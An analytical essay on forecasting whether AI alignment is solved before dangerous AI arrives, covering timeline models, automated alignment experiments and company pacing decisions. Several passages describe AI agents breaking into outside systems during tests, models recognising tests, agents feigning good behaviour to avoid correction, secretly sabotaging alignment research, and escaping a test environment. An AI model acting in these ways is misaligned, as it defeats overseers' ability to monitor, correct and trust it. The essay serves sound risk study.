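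This illustration also provides a check on the basic model, because s is 0.1 here only if the total amount of work doubles every year. Starting from 10,000 person-years, ten years of doubling would bring the total to about 10 million, far more than human researchers could do. Anyone who uses a rate as high as 0.1 therefore needs a reason to think that alignment is easier than this range implies, or that AI systems will do most of the work.

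The illustration assumes that alignment is solvable. When a reader asked about impossible tasks, Cotton-Barratt said to estimate the chance that the problem can be solved, which is q, using everything known so far, and multiply by it. Past failure should lower q, but here only slightly. Someone who began with q at 90%, and gave a 25% chance that 10,000 person-years would be enough if alignment was solvable, should lower q to about 87% after that much work fails to solve it. Multiplying by 87% reduces the larger field's chance from 35% to 30%.

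Cotton-Barratt also discusses a more mathematical starting point, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general AI. It leads to a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very difficult cases. The chance that one more unit of work succeeds is then α/z, where z is the total work so far and α is a constant that depends on how thick the tail is. As in the even spread, this chance falls as the total grows. But α is hard to estimate by introspection, and Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to guess an upper limit for the difficulty.

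He doesn't recommend either model to people who know more about the problem than it assumes. If they already have a slow but certain way to solve it, most of the probability should be near the amount of work that would take. If they can see that a solution isn't close, they should assign little probability to solving the problem in the next few months. He also warns that a single part of a problem may contain almost all of its difficulty, so a field could finish nine of the ten parts it had listed and still have nearly all the work left to do.

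An uncertain deadline makes the total amount of work uncertain. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. If it comes early, people will have done much less work by then. If the total in the earlier illustration is 20,000 person-years before an early deadline and 200,000 before a late one, the chances of success, given that alignment is solvable, are 10% and 43%. Someone who thinks early arrival has an 18% chance should then put the overall chance of success at 37%, and someone who gives it even odds should put it at 27%.

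He mainly wanted to know where to put extra effort, which makes more difference on a problem that gets less work. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians. These put early AI at about 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work at about 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the total work on the late problem at about ten times the total on the early one. The product is 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI. When he assumed instead that work today mainly attracts more work later, extra work aimed at late AI was worth 50% more than extra work aimed at early AI. For someone who now thinks early and late arrival equally likely, 0.22 becomes 1, and both versions would favour preparing for early AI if the other estimates stayed the same.

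### How total risk changes with the date

The models so far treat alignment as either solved or unsolved. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree. McAleese estimates the probability that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived in a given year, then compares that risk with the other dangers people face while they wait.

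McAleese put the risk at 50% for arrival in 2022. He thought it might have been 90% or more with no alignment work at all, but some work had been done. The philosopher Toby Ord's lower estimate of 10% for this century already allows for a lot of future effort. McAleese guessed that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so it would be 40% in 2032, 20% in 2052, and close to zero after 50 years. He suggested calling alignment solved when the risk has fallen to something like 1 in 1,000.

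Waiting has a downside because superintelligence, if aligned, could protect people from other catastrophes. McAleese separates *state risks*, which accumulate while the world remains vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come all at once with a particular event. Nuclear war and asteroids are state risks, while the arrival of superintelligence or another dangerous technology is a step risk.

McAleese uses Ord's figures to put state risk at about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much. If there were no other dangers, people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk. Other future technologies pose a bigger risk. Ord gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers caused by people and 1 in 50 for other such dangers, or about 8% together. Spread evenly over a century, that is less than a tenth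 of a point a year. Delay reduces total risk as long as each year of research removes more than that, though a single invention could also bring the danger suddenly. McAleese concludes that a year's delay is probably worthwhile but that a delay of several centuries probably isn't.

The steady one-point decline is the weakest part of the model. A reviewer of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* doubted that going from 50% to 49% would take as long as going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected diminishing returns to be offset as the field grew and its research became more relevant closer to superintelligence. He accepted that he might have underestimated them, and added an exponential curve to his graph. The reviewer's condition matches Cotton-Barratt's even spread, in which the chance of success rises steadily only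 if total work keeps multiplying by the same factor.

Time matters less in McAleese's model than in the basic one. Suppose superintelligence arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, starting in 2022. In McAleese's model, the average risk on arrival is then about 45%, and halving the rate lowers it to 40%. In the basic model, the same change reduces the chance of missing the deadline from 75% to 59%. McAleese assumes that half of all futures would avoid catastrophe even if superintelligence came at once, while the basic model doesn't cover what happens after a missed deadline. Treating every missed deadline as a catastrophe would therefore make time look more important than McAleese thinks it is.

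A delay can also affect several inputs at once. If laws hold back AI development while computer chips keep improving, more organisations will be able to afford superintelligence when the laws lapse. McAleese fears that they would race harder and be more difficult to coordinate. In the basic model, such a delay would lower d at first but raise it later, and would lengthen the adoption lag because more developers would need to use the method.

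Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) looks for the best date to launch superintelligence rather than the chance that alignment is solved by a certain date. He too assumes that safety work gradually lowers the risk. But he counts much more harm from waiting than McAleese does, because he includes the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, many of whom superintelligent medicine might have saved. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if aging stopped. On life expectancy alone, they should then prefer launching immediately to never launching unless the risk of everyone dying is above about 97%, since 40 is about 3% of 1,400.

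When he allows people to wait for safer AI, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, and also if progress is very slow, because people gain so little by waiting. It is longest when progress is fairly slow. So two people can both recommend an early launch while disagreeing about whether alignment will be solved by then.

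Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, so anyone who gives them weight has reason to wait longer. He says that very long delays can be best from that point of view if they reduce existential risk. For many of his settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This fits the case where researchers need advanced AI to find an alignment method, provided the pause comes before the AI can take over.

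### Forecasts that depend on the arrival date

Forecasters can also estimate the risk for each arrival date directly, without equations. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) invited people to do this because he knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with timelines. He also posted his own answer, which he described as exploratory.

| When AGI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Risk of existential catastrophe from AI if it does | Contribution to the total |
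|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Readers with different timelines can keep Lifland's risk column and replace his probabilities for the arrival dates. Someone who gives 60% to 2025–2030, 30% to 2030–2040 and 10% to 2040–2060 gets a total risk of 57.5%. Moving most of the probability decades earlier raises the risk by only seven points, because Lifland thought timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

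His risk estimate falls by five points from the late 2020s to the 2030s, then takes about twice as long to fall another five. This pattern is closer to Cotton-Barratt's diminishing returns than to McAleese's steady decline. The decline is also much flatter than in the basic model with a known deadline, where the inputs from the first example give a 91% chance of missing a deadline two years away and a 12% chance of missing one forty years away.

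Lifland divides the 50% chance of success into three parts, which helps explain why the date matters so little to him.

- *Easy alignment, 10%*: common-sense safety work turns out to be enough. Extra time hardly changes this.
- *Technical work, 20%*: researchers solve a hard problem without much help from governments, and probably with a lot of help from weaker AI. More time lets the field grow. But he isn't sure how much it helps, because longer timelines might mean less time with the strong systems that researchers need.
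- *Technical work with time bought by coordination, 20%*: governments or companies slow down while AI is useful for research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. He was unsure whether later arrival would help here. There would probably be more alarming incidents to motivate people, but the leading developers by then might not care about alignment at all.

Only the second and third parts involve a race like the one in the basic model. The second depends mainly on s, and the third on people's ability to lower d at the right moment.

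The three parts allow for alignment being solved after the first AGI arrives, so they don't imply a 50% chance that it is solved before then. When a commenter asked whether Lifland meant that misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe, he said no. He thought it very likely that people have to solve alignment "at some point", because they need powerful aligned AI to achieve humanity's potential. But he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak.

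His 50% therefore includes some solutions that come after the first AGI. If people never solved alignment but kept AI under control forever, he might still count the result as an existential catastrophe, since they would have lost most of what they could have achieved. The deadline in his forecast is the point when that potential is permanently lost. Using his 50% as the chance of meeting an earlier deadline, such as the arrival of AGI, would make success look more likely than he said it was.

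Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% risk from misalignment assumes a coordinated and well-funded effort, and it depends more on that effort than on when AGI arrives. According to Transformer, he wrote that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks it would probably be lower still if the whole world tried very hard. Two futures in which AGI arrives in the same year could therefore have very different risks, but Lifland's table would average them and not show the difference.

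The 7% isn't a direct estimate of the chance of missing the deadline either. Someone who put q at 90% would expect at least 10% of futures to lack a solution, however much time and money people had. To agree with Greenblatt, they would have to believe that people could survive some of those futures, for example by never building systems they can't align.

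## What current evidence says about which comes first

Estimators have to judge how likely a solution or a deadline is in a given year from evidence such as how fast AI is improving, how well alignment methods work on today's models, and what companies do when their safety work falls behind. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from the AI companies. These companies see new models first, but they also have products to sell, so what they publish is most convincing when it is unflattering or outsiders can check it.

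### How soon the deadline may come

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, the deadline is more likely to arrive in any given year than older trends suggest. He also worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That would be a disaster, but it isn't necessarily the deadline for preventing a world takeover, because people might still regain control.

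METR, a research organisation, tracks AI progress by measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes METR's graph as a sign that this length is growing exponentially. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His main caveat is that nobody knows what happens once AI does most AI research. Progress could fizzle out for lack of computer chips, or it could "go vertical".

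Alexander also estimates how long after AGI people would reach the "point of no return", when they could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. This is close to the takeover deadline. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years, 50% less than ten, and 75% less than fifty. Those figures correspond to constant yearly rates of about 10%, 7% and 3%, so no single rate fits his view. An estimate based on his view should use a high rate for the first few years after AGI and a lower one later.

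### What automated researchers have achieved

The most direct recent evidence on how fast a solution might arrive is an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned AI agents to correct faults in other models. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

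They chose ten faults:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests that come in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing its results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged so that failing to improve on any one test made the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's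 general abilities, and they kept one further test hidden from the agents.

The agents found methods that closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the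 gap and six researchers closed 20% on average, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average person's idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150, so the search is cheap wherever a good test exists.

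In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Many plans for aligning superintelligence depend on this arrangement, in which a weaker AI aligns its stronger successor. However, Sonnet was directly optimizing for the audit that produced these figures, and the difference in ability between the two models was small.

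These results justify a higher estimate of the yearly chance of solving the parts of alignment that researchers can measure. They are much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has a test for. Cotton-Barratt warned that a single part of a problem may contain most of its difficulty. If the untested faults are that part, the agents could correct all ten faults and leave most of the work undone.

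Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. With 30-minute trials, five agents can try 150 methods in a couple of days. If each trial took three days, trying 150 methods would take them three months.

Until recently, AI's help with alignment research may have been modest. A footnote to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* mentions a late-2025 poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools were raising it by about 11–33%. The poll was informal and the tools have improved since, but a risk estimate that assumes AI had already multiplied the speed of alignment research by 2025 needs better evidence.

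### How well present methods work

Leike bases his optimism mainly on automated audits. One AI puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could avoid by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI then judges what happened. Anthropic's models improved on these audits over about six months of 2025, as did OpenAI's and Google's at around the same time. Leike had been nervous enough earlier that year to write an internal memo about it, but simple remedies worked. After Anthropic added some training data and exercises aimed at harmful behaviour by AI agents, the rate fell to nearly zero.

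Some of the improvement could have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 especially good at recognising tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of the progress, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

The evidence was less encouraging the following summer, when AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for the behaviours involved. In August 2026, the company also raised its rating of the risk posed by misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's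 Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

An audit can give false comfort, partly because it can miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, an audit of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. If a company then deploys the model for millions of tasks, the fault will occur hundreds of times.

The incidents aren't a reason to discard Leike's evidence. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive released models, and it suspects better training is the reason. Developers had the chance to learn from failures that people survived, as optimists expect. But the 2025 audits were worse at finding serious faults than they seemed, so anyone who raised their estimate of the chance of a solution because those audits looked good should reverse part of that increase.

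### Why good behaviour now may not carry over

Even a perfect audit of today's models would not settle whether the same methods work on stronger ones. Suppose someone gives a method a 50% chance of working on superintelligence. They expect today's models to behave well with 95% probability if the method will work, and with 80% probability if it won't, because people can easily supervise weak models. Seeing today's models behave well then raises the 50% only to about 54%. To learn more, researchers need observations that would be unlikely if the method were going to fail later.

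In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says he thinks most current models are well aligned. But he argues that researchers have made few observations of the harder case, in which a model's work is too complicated for anyone to judge. When a person can read a record of what a model did and see that it was wrong, they know what to correct. They lose that check in the harder case, which he says current models haven't reached.

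In early 2024 he described three ways training could produce a dangerously misaligned model, and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem.

| What causes the misalignment | His estimate in early 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict large amounts of text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | It looks unlikely, and he now says 1–5% |
| Training by reward brings out a bad character that the model learned to imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but the bad characters were easy to detect |
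| Training by reward on long projects in the real world produces an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Companies have done little of this training so far |

The last row worries him most. An AI that is trained to run a business for years is rewarded for gathering resources and influence. It might come to want them for its own purposes and behave well in training to avoid being corrected. Rewarding good results would then no longer change its goals, because its results would already look good. He sees companies moving towards this kind of training. If he is right, the evidence from 2025 is about the easier faults, and the yearly chance of a full solution should stay fairly low until researchers have studied the hard ones.

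He thinks researchers can study these problems before a dangerous AI exists. They can deliberately build a small model with a hidden fault, then check whether their methods find and remove it. They can also try to read a model's internal workings. A more capable model can deceive more convincingly, but he sees no equally basic reason why it should get better at deceiving without thinking about the deception.

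Leike agrees that overseeing superhuman systems is unsolved, but his plan to automate alignment research would leave most of the problem to AI systems whose work people can still understand. In 2025, his team made little progress on hard tasks with no clear right answer, such as choosing which research to pursue. He suggests working around this by having AI models try many ideas, selecting the interesting results, and repeating those experiments many times with the models to gain confidence in the results.

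In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. They focus on the possibility that the agents do honest work but people wrongly conclude that the next generation is safe. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

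The danger comes from tasks on which human judgment is systematically mistaken, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a far more capable system. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people can't see. The agents also share training data and methods, so they may all make the same mistake. For example, if three independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the tests share a blind spot and always fail together, that chance is 10%. Repeating an experiment with copies of one AI reduces random errors but doesn't remove shared ones.

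In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But an AI company that wrongly believes its next model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Capability researchers have an easier task because they can test whether a new model does better. So the same AI help could shorten the time until the deadline more than it shortens the time needed to find a reliable solution.

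Bowkis and colleagues argue that this failure is possible but don't estimate its probability. They describe two ways to avoid it: training agents on tasks people can check and predicting how well the skill will carry over, or splitting a hard task into parts that people can check. Neither works reliably yet, so an estimator who requires developers to have good reason to believe a method works should use a lower rate than one who requires only that it works.

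Alexander thinks the outcome depends on whether the least capable AI that can solve alignment arrives before AI that can take people past the point of no return. The first might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because companies could run millions of copies. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI researchers at that level arrive in the early 2030s and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so they would have roughly five to ten years to solve alignment.

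He acknowledges that an AI could deliberately do poor alignment research. He replies that a misaligned AI would want to align its successor to itself, so it would have to do good research in secret while giving people false results. People might catch that. This is a fair reply to the fear of sabotage, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

### How quickly developers would adopt a method

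There is less evidence on the adoption lag. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise that day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. Companies can evidently copy a safety practice within months when it places little burden on them. An alignment method that made their models slower or less useful might take longer to adopt.

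Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow. When new recruits say they joined because of a particular practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. This could shorten the time other companies take to adopt it. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field, which brings the deadline closer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that this is a poor bargain if the standard at the top is inadequate.

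The lag also has to be short for every company that could build a dangerous model. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leader aligns its first dangerous model but its rivals take two years to adopt the method, several of them could build dangerous models without using it. Laws could require adoption, but he points out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that passing them takes time.

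### Decisions that gained or lost time

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge might have delayed the deadline when delay mattered most, though dropping it didn't immediately speed up development. Estimators who had counted on the pledge should expect the deadline sooner, or at least be less sure that companies will keep promises to slow down.

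OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt gained time if the deadline is the model's public release, but it may have gained little if the deadline is the moment when AI systems can take over, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for research. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had also paused training of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it.

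In his September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. The earlier worked example assumed a known deadline five years away, a 90% chance that alignment is solvable, a discovery rate of 0.1 a year and a one-year adoption lag. Under those assumptions, one extra year raises the chance of solving alignment in time from 29.7% to 35.4%, and two raise it to 40.6%. The improvement would be much larger only if alignment research were more productive than in the example. One reason to think it would be is Amodei's claim that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", whereas those of 2023 were too weak to study for this purpose, so slowing down then would have made little sense.

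At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and security. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He still rejects a pause but proposes that laws require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

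*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of how much time each measure gains. The estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
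| Waiting period of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week gained would hardly change the chance that a solution comes first. The delay could do more good by speeding up the solution, if Anthropic uses the time well. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

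Amodei and Lifland disagree about which restrictions would help most. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model if its safety hasn't kept up with its abilities. Lifland supports this too, but he puts more hope in limiting how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Blocking unsafe models works only if someone can tell which models are unsafe, and he expects disputes about this because the science of assessing risk is immature. A limit on computing power would delay the deadline even if those disputes weren't settled.

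### Whether more time would be enough

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and that the US lead over China isn't long enough for that without an international agreement. Such an agreement may be unlikely. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the US government decided today that it wanted one and approached China. He still thinks time is valuable, and estimates that a very good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one.

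The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more pessimistic in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It agrees with Yudkowsky that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but expects that without retries people would very likely settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred years. It gives the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed by the year 500 that the Sun goes around the Earth, and many still believed this until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope. With superintelligence, people might not discover such a mistake until it kills everyone.

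On this view, delaying the deadline helps little unless people also find a safe way to discover their mistakes. Astronomers were able to correct their theory without a disaster because someone built a better instrument. Similarly, AI researchers could discover some mistakes before the critical attempt if they learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, or build realistic but harmless models to practise on. The institute would reply that superintelligence may differ from anything they can practise on. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the same point, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled it, because no one has yet tested a method on an AI far more capable than people.

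Another reason for pessimism is how little effort society is making. Apollo engineers worked through tiny details, ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Cryptographers typically spend years trying to break a new code before anyone relies on it. Some critics see nothing comparable in AI. They point out that companies invest far more in capabilities than in safety, lobby against regulation, and abandon commitments when they become inconvenient. They also think that planning to have AI solve alignment amounts to admitting that people can't do it in time. These critics believe that if developers do succeed, it will be through luck, and some of them can't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25%.

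The critics' argument concerns both how fast a solution arrives and whether anyone would notice if a supposed solution was wrong. It is strong if alignment is as hard as the Apollo program on Olah's scale, but if alignment is closer to the steam engine, a careless society might still solve it. Since the critics made this case in early 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower progress and both companies have paused or delayed training, which is more than the critics had reason to expect. But these steps were voluntary, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a voluntary commitment in February.

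## Calculating the risk that remains under each reading

An estimator who has estimated the chance that developers solve alignment in time needs only two more numbers to calculate the remaining risk: the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe if developers miss the deadline, and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in some other way.

The figures in this example only illustrate the method. Suppose alignment is solvable and developers have a 27% chance of solving it in time, which is what the basic model gives for a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, a deadline rate of 0.2 a year and a one-year adoption lag. If they don't, misaligned AI has a 60% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In every future without that catastrophe, AI has a 10% chance of causing a different one, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship.

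### Solved in time and solvable in principle

The table shows what happens in 1,000 such futures.

| | Futures | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | Other AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers solve alignment in time | 270 | 0 | 27 | 243 |
| They don't | 730 | 438 | 29 | 263 |
| Total | 1,000 | 438 | 56 | 506 |

If "solved" means solved in time, only the 270 futures in the top row count. Catastrophe happens in 27 of them, so the remaining risk is 10%.

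If "solved" means solvable in principle, all 1,000 futures count, because alignment is solvable in every one of them. The risk after a missed deadline is 60% plus a tenth of the other 40%, or 64%. The remaining risk is therefore

0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.64 ≈ 49%

Both figures come from the same beliefs about AI. The person who made the estimate would put the overall risk at nearly 50%, but a reader who is confident that alignment is solvable and is told that the risk is "10% if alignment is solved" might conclude that the overall risk is about 10%.

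Learning that alignment is solvable changes the estimate very little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is unsolvable, and that the risk in that case is also 64%. The overall risk would then be 51%, and learning for certain that a method exists would lower it by less than two percentage points. Learning that developers will have a method in use by the deadline would lower it by about 41 points.

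The chance of solving alignment in time affects only one of the two figures. If developers had a 60% chance instead of 27%, the risk given "solvable in principle" would fall from 49% to 32%, but the risk given "solved in time" would stay at 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the 10% figure and still disagree widely about how likely developers are to solve alignment in time.

For simplicity, the example assumes that a timely solution prevents every catastrophe from misaligned AI, including any that later and more capable systems might cause. It also assumes that other catastrophes are equally likely whether or not developers have solved alignment, although obedient AI could make some of them more likely. If solving alignment in time doubled the other risks to 20%, the remaining risk would be 20% given "solved in time" and 52% given "solvable in principle". Solving alignment in time would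 make catastrophe more likely overall only if it raised the other risks above 64%.

### Solved eventually

A study of only people who eventually learned to swim would find hardly any childhood drownings, even among those who took their first lesson at fifty. This is because the study leaves out everyone who drowned before learning, not because lessons at fifty protected anyone at six.

The "solved eventually" reading leaves out futures in the same way. Suppose that a catastrophe from misaligned AI ends all research, that other catastrophes don't, and that surviving researchers keep working until they find a method. Developers solve alignment in time in 270 futures. In another 292, they miss the deadline but misaligned AI causes no catastrophe, so researchers find a method later. Alignment is therefore solved eventually in 562 futures. Catastrophe happens in 56 of them, so the remaining risk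 is again 10%.

The figure is the same as for "solved in time", but for a different reason. In the 270 futures with a timely solution, alignment prevented a catastrophe that otherwise had a 60% chance of happening. In the 292 futures with a late one, people escaped catastrophe before they found the method, perhaps because the AI was too weak or other safeguards held. The calculation excludes the 438 futures in which they didn't escape.

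The figure doesn't depend on all the survivors finding a method. If only half of them did, 416 futures would contain an eventual solution and about 42 of those would end in catastrophe, which is still 10%.

The remaining risk under the "solved eventually" reading depends on whether research can continue after misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe. If it always continues, somebody finds a method in all 1,000 futures, so "solved eventually" excludes none of them and the remaining risk returns to 49%. If research continues after only some catastrophes, the risk falls between 49% and the figure for the case where it never continues.

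| Share of misaligned-AI catastrophes after which somebody still finds a method | Remaining risk given "solved eventually" |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A quarter | 25% |
| Half | 35% |
| All | 49% |

Extinction ends human research, but powerless survivors of a takeover could still find an alignment method, and the AI systems might find one themselves. A misaligned AI that wants to build a more capable successor has a reason to learn how to control the successor's goals. If it succeeds, a working method exists even though people have died or lost power. Someone who assumes that alignment is solved eventually should therefore say whether a discovery by AI counts. If it does, research could continue after extinction, and the remaining risk could be close to 49% even if misaligned AI always kills everyone.

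The remaining risk also depends on the assumption that other catastrophes don't stop research. If an engineered pandemic or an automated war would end it, and such a disaster always comes before any late solution in the 730 futures with a missed deadline, then 29 more futures drop out. Of the 533 left, 27 end in catastrophe, a risk of about 5%. That is lower than the 10% for "solved in time", although nobody is any safer. The figure is lower because an eventual solution would be evidence that people had survived nearly everything up to the day they found it, while a timely solution shows only that they had survived until the deadline.

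### Methods that people know but don't use

Developers can also find a method before the deadline and fail to use it in time. In the basic model, they find one before the deadline in about 33% of futures but have adopted it by then in only 27%. In the remaining 6%, somebody builds or runs the dangerous systems without the known method.

If "solved" requires only that somebody has found a method by the deadline, these futures count as solved, and the remaining risk is

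(0.27 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.64) / 0.33 ≈ 20%

If "solved" also requires adoption, the remaining risk is 10%. More than half of the 20% comes from misaligned AI, which may surprise readers who thought the condition excluded it.

Michael Dickens's steam-engine reply to Hubinger describes two failures. In one, a company knows how to align superintelligence but skips the work. In the other, a company overlooks something and never has a working method for the system that matters. Dickens imagines that some tinkering would have fixed the second company's methods, but that the system gets past the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults and escapes a secure test environment before anyone can try.

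Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction through misalignment assumes that alignment is easy and that methods for weaker AI also work on superintelligence. He doesn't explain what the 10% consists of, but since he assumes the methods work, most of it is presumably the risk that developers apply them carelessly or not at all. He thinks a sufficiently careful company could reduce that risk by building the first superintelligence, but that none of the leading companies has credibly shown it would do the right thing.

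His condition therefore requires that a working method exist, but not that developers adopt it. Adding his 10% to the example gives a remaining risk of 19%, since other catastrophes occur in a tenth of the other 90% of futures. If the condition also required every developer who could build such a system to use the method properly, it would exclude nearly all of his 10%, and the remaining risk would return to about 10%.

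Counting adoption as part of "solved" moves the danger that developers won't adopt a solution into the chance that they don't solve alignment in time. In the example, requiring adoption lowers the chance that the condition is met from 33% to 27% but leaves the overall risk at 49%. Either definition works if the estimator uses it throughout.

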